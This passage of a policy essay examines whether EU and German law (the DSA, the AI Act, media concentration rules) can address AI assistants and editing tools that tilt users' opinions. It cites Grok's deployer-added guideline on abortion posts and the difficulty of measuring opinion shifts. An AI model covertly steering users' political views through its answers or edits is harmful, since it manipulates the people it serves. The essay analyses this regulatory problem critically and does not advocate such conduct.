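The word "strategic" excludes more cases. If a model unintentionally leans towards gun control because of its training data, its edits may shift opinion without any strategy. The guideline that tilted Grok's explanations of posts about abortion comes closer to being strategic, because a person wrote it. But X added it when deploying the model, while the code's assessments concern the model and the risks that stem from it. xAI and X belong to the same group, so the developer could hardly claim not to know about the guideline. If the deployer were unrelated, the developer might never see the instruction.

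The DSA is better suited to such instructions because it applies to the platform. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse, elections and freedom of expression. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a court would count biased edits among these risks before research has established that they affect civic life. That standard is too strict, at least for the duty to assess, because the DSA refers to "actual or foreseeable" effects, and assessing a risk includes considering harm that has not been proven. Their doubt is more convincing for the duty to reduce risks, since a company can reply that a slight lean in wording has no known effect on anyone's vote.

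The argument by Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore holds for the edit itself, which remains lawful, and for small models. It is overstated for very large platforms, which must examine such a feature, though they may then keep it. They also describe the AI Act as not yet in force, but its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also question whether the EU will enforce its existing rules, given technology companies' opposition. The Commission did fine X 120 million euros in December 2025, the first time it found a breach of the DSA. The breaches concerned misleading verification badges, the archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok on X, prompted by sexualised fake images, and extended an older one to cover X's switch to a Grok-based recommender system. The fine shows that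 the Commission is willing to penalise a powerful company, but not that it could prove a shift in opinion, since none of the three breaches required that.

### Units, causes and records

The problem of weighting different media, which defeated the KEK, would be greater for AI assistants. Television and newspapers both offer everyone the same content, whereas an assistant may give a recipe to one user and voting advice to the next. Suppose a company has 15 per cent of television viewing and its assistant answers half of all questions put to AI. If a share of questions counts one tenth as much as a share of viewing, the company scores 20 points. If it counts half as much, the company scores 40. The company exceeds a limit of 30 at any weight above 0.3, and no one has evidence to show whether the right weight is higher or lower than that.

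A regulator could measure changes in opinion instead of inspecting a model's weights, but detecting small changes requires very large samples. Suppose an instruction to an assistant moves one voter in 100 from one side to the other on an evenly divided question. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting this would need about 39,000 people using the assistant with the instruction and another 39,000 using it without. The company could run this test on its own users in an afternoon, but an outside authority would have to recruit almost 80,000 people, and the company could change the instruction before the authority finished.

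German television is easier to supervise than AI assistants, partly because broadcasters, advertisers and regulators all accept one set of audience figures. No comparable figures exist for assistants. According to *KEK media concentration report documents new threats to diversity of opinion* (Schmitz-Berndt, 2025), the KEK wants to be responsible for independent audits of audience measurement systems. Audited figures on reach would be better than companies' announcements, but they would not show what users did with the advice. Researchers need access to the platforms' records to find that out. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that every platform had withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to fund an independent body for such access.

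### Which authority may act

Even an authority with good evidence may lack the power to act on it. Under the EU's country-of-origin principle, a platform generally answers to the country where it is established. Google, for example, has its European headquarters in Ireland. Busch and Oster write that the EU's Court of Justice has made it even harder for other countries to claim an exception. They want the German states to amend their treaties so that German media law also binds providers based elsewhere in the EU. But a state treaty cannot override EU law, so the amendments would help only within the exceptions the court allows.

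Several authorities can also have jurisdiction over the same product. In September 2025, German media and digital organisations complained to the Federal Network Agency under the DSA about Google's AI Overviews (Brooker, 2025, *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews*). Four months later, the state media authorities opened their own case under the media treaty. The federal government's draft law on the AI Act would give the Network Agency most of the supervision and leave the states responsible only for journalism and advertising by media companies. Each authority examines one aspect of the product, such as its labels, placement or market position, and none is responsible for assessing its overall influence.

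One reason to keep these powers apart is that whoever measures influence on opinion in order to limit it also learns how to exert it. German law tries to keep broadcasting supervision at a distance from the government. For that reason, private radio companies quoted in a paper from the Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz, a state chancellery, welcomed leaving media questions about AI to the state media authorities. Oster and Busch conclude that operators of AI search engines can in principle invoke freedom of communication, so any restriction must be proportionate.

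The danger grows when a rule concerns what people see. Busch and Oster recommend that the DSA make especially trustworthy sources more visible, such as public broadcasters, good journalism, research institutions and the authorities of the EU and its member states. A government that counts as a trusted source has an obvious interest in the ranking. The KEK's crude measure was safer in this respect because a minute of any programme counted the same, so no official had to judge what the programme said.

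To avoid judging opinions, a regulator of editing tools could use the writer's own draft as the baseline. It could repeat the balanced test that Tsirtsis and colleagues ran and require that editing leave the average stance on gun control unchanged. But when someone asks an assistant an open question about gun control, there is no draft to compare with the answer, so somebody has to decide what a balanced answer would contain.
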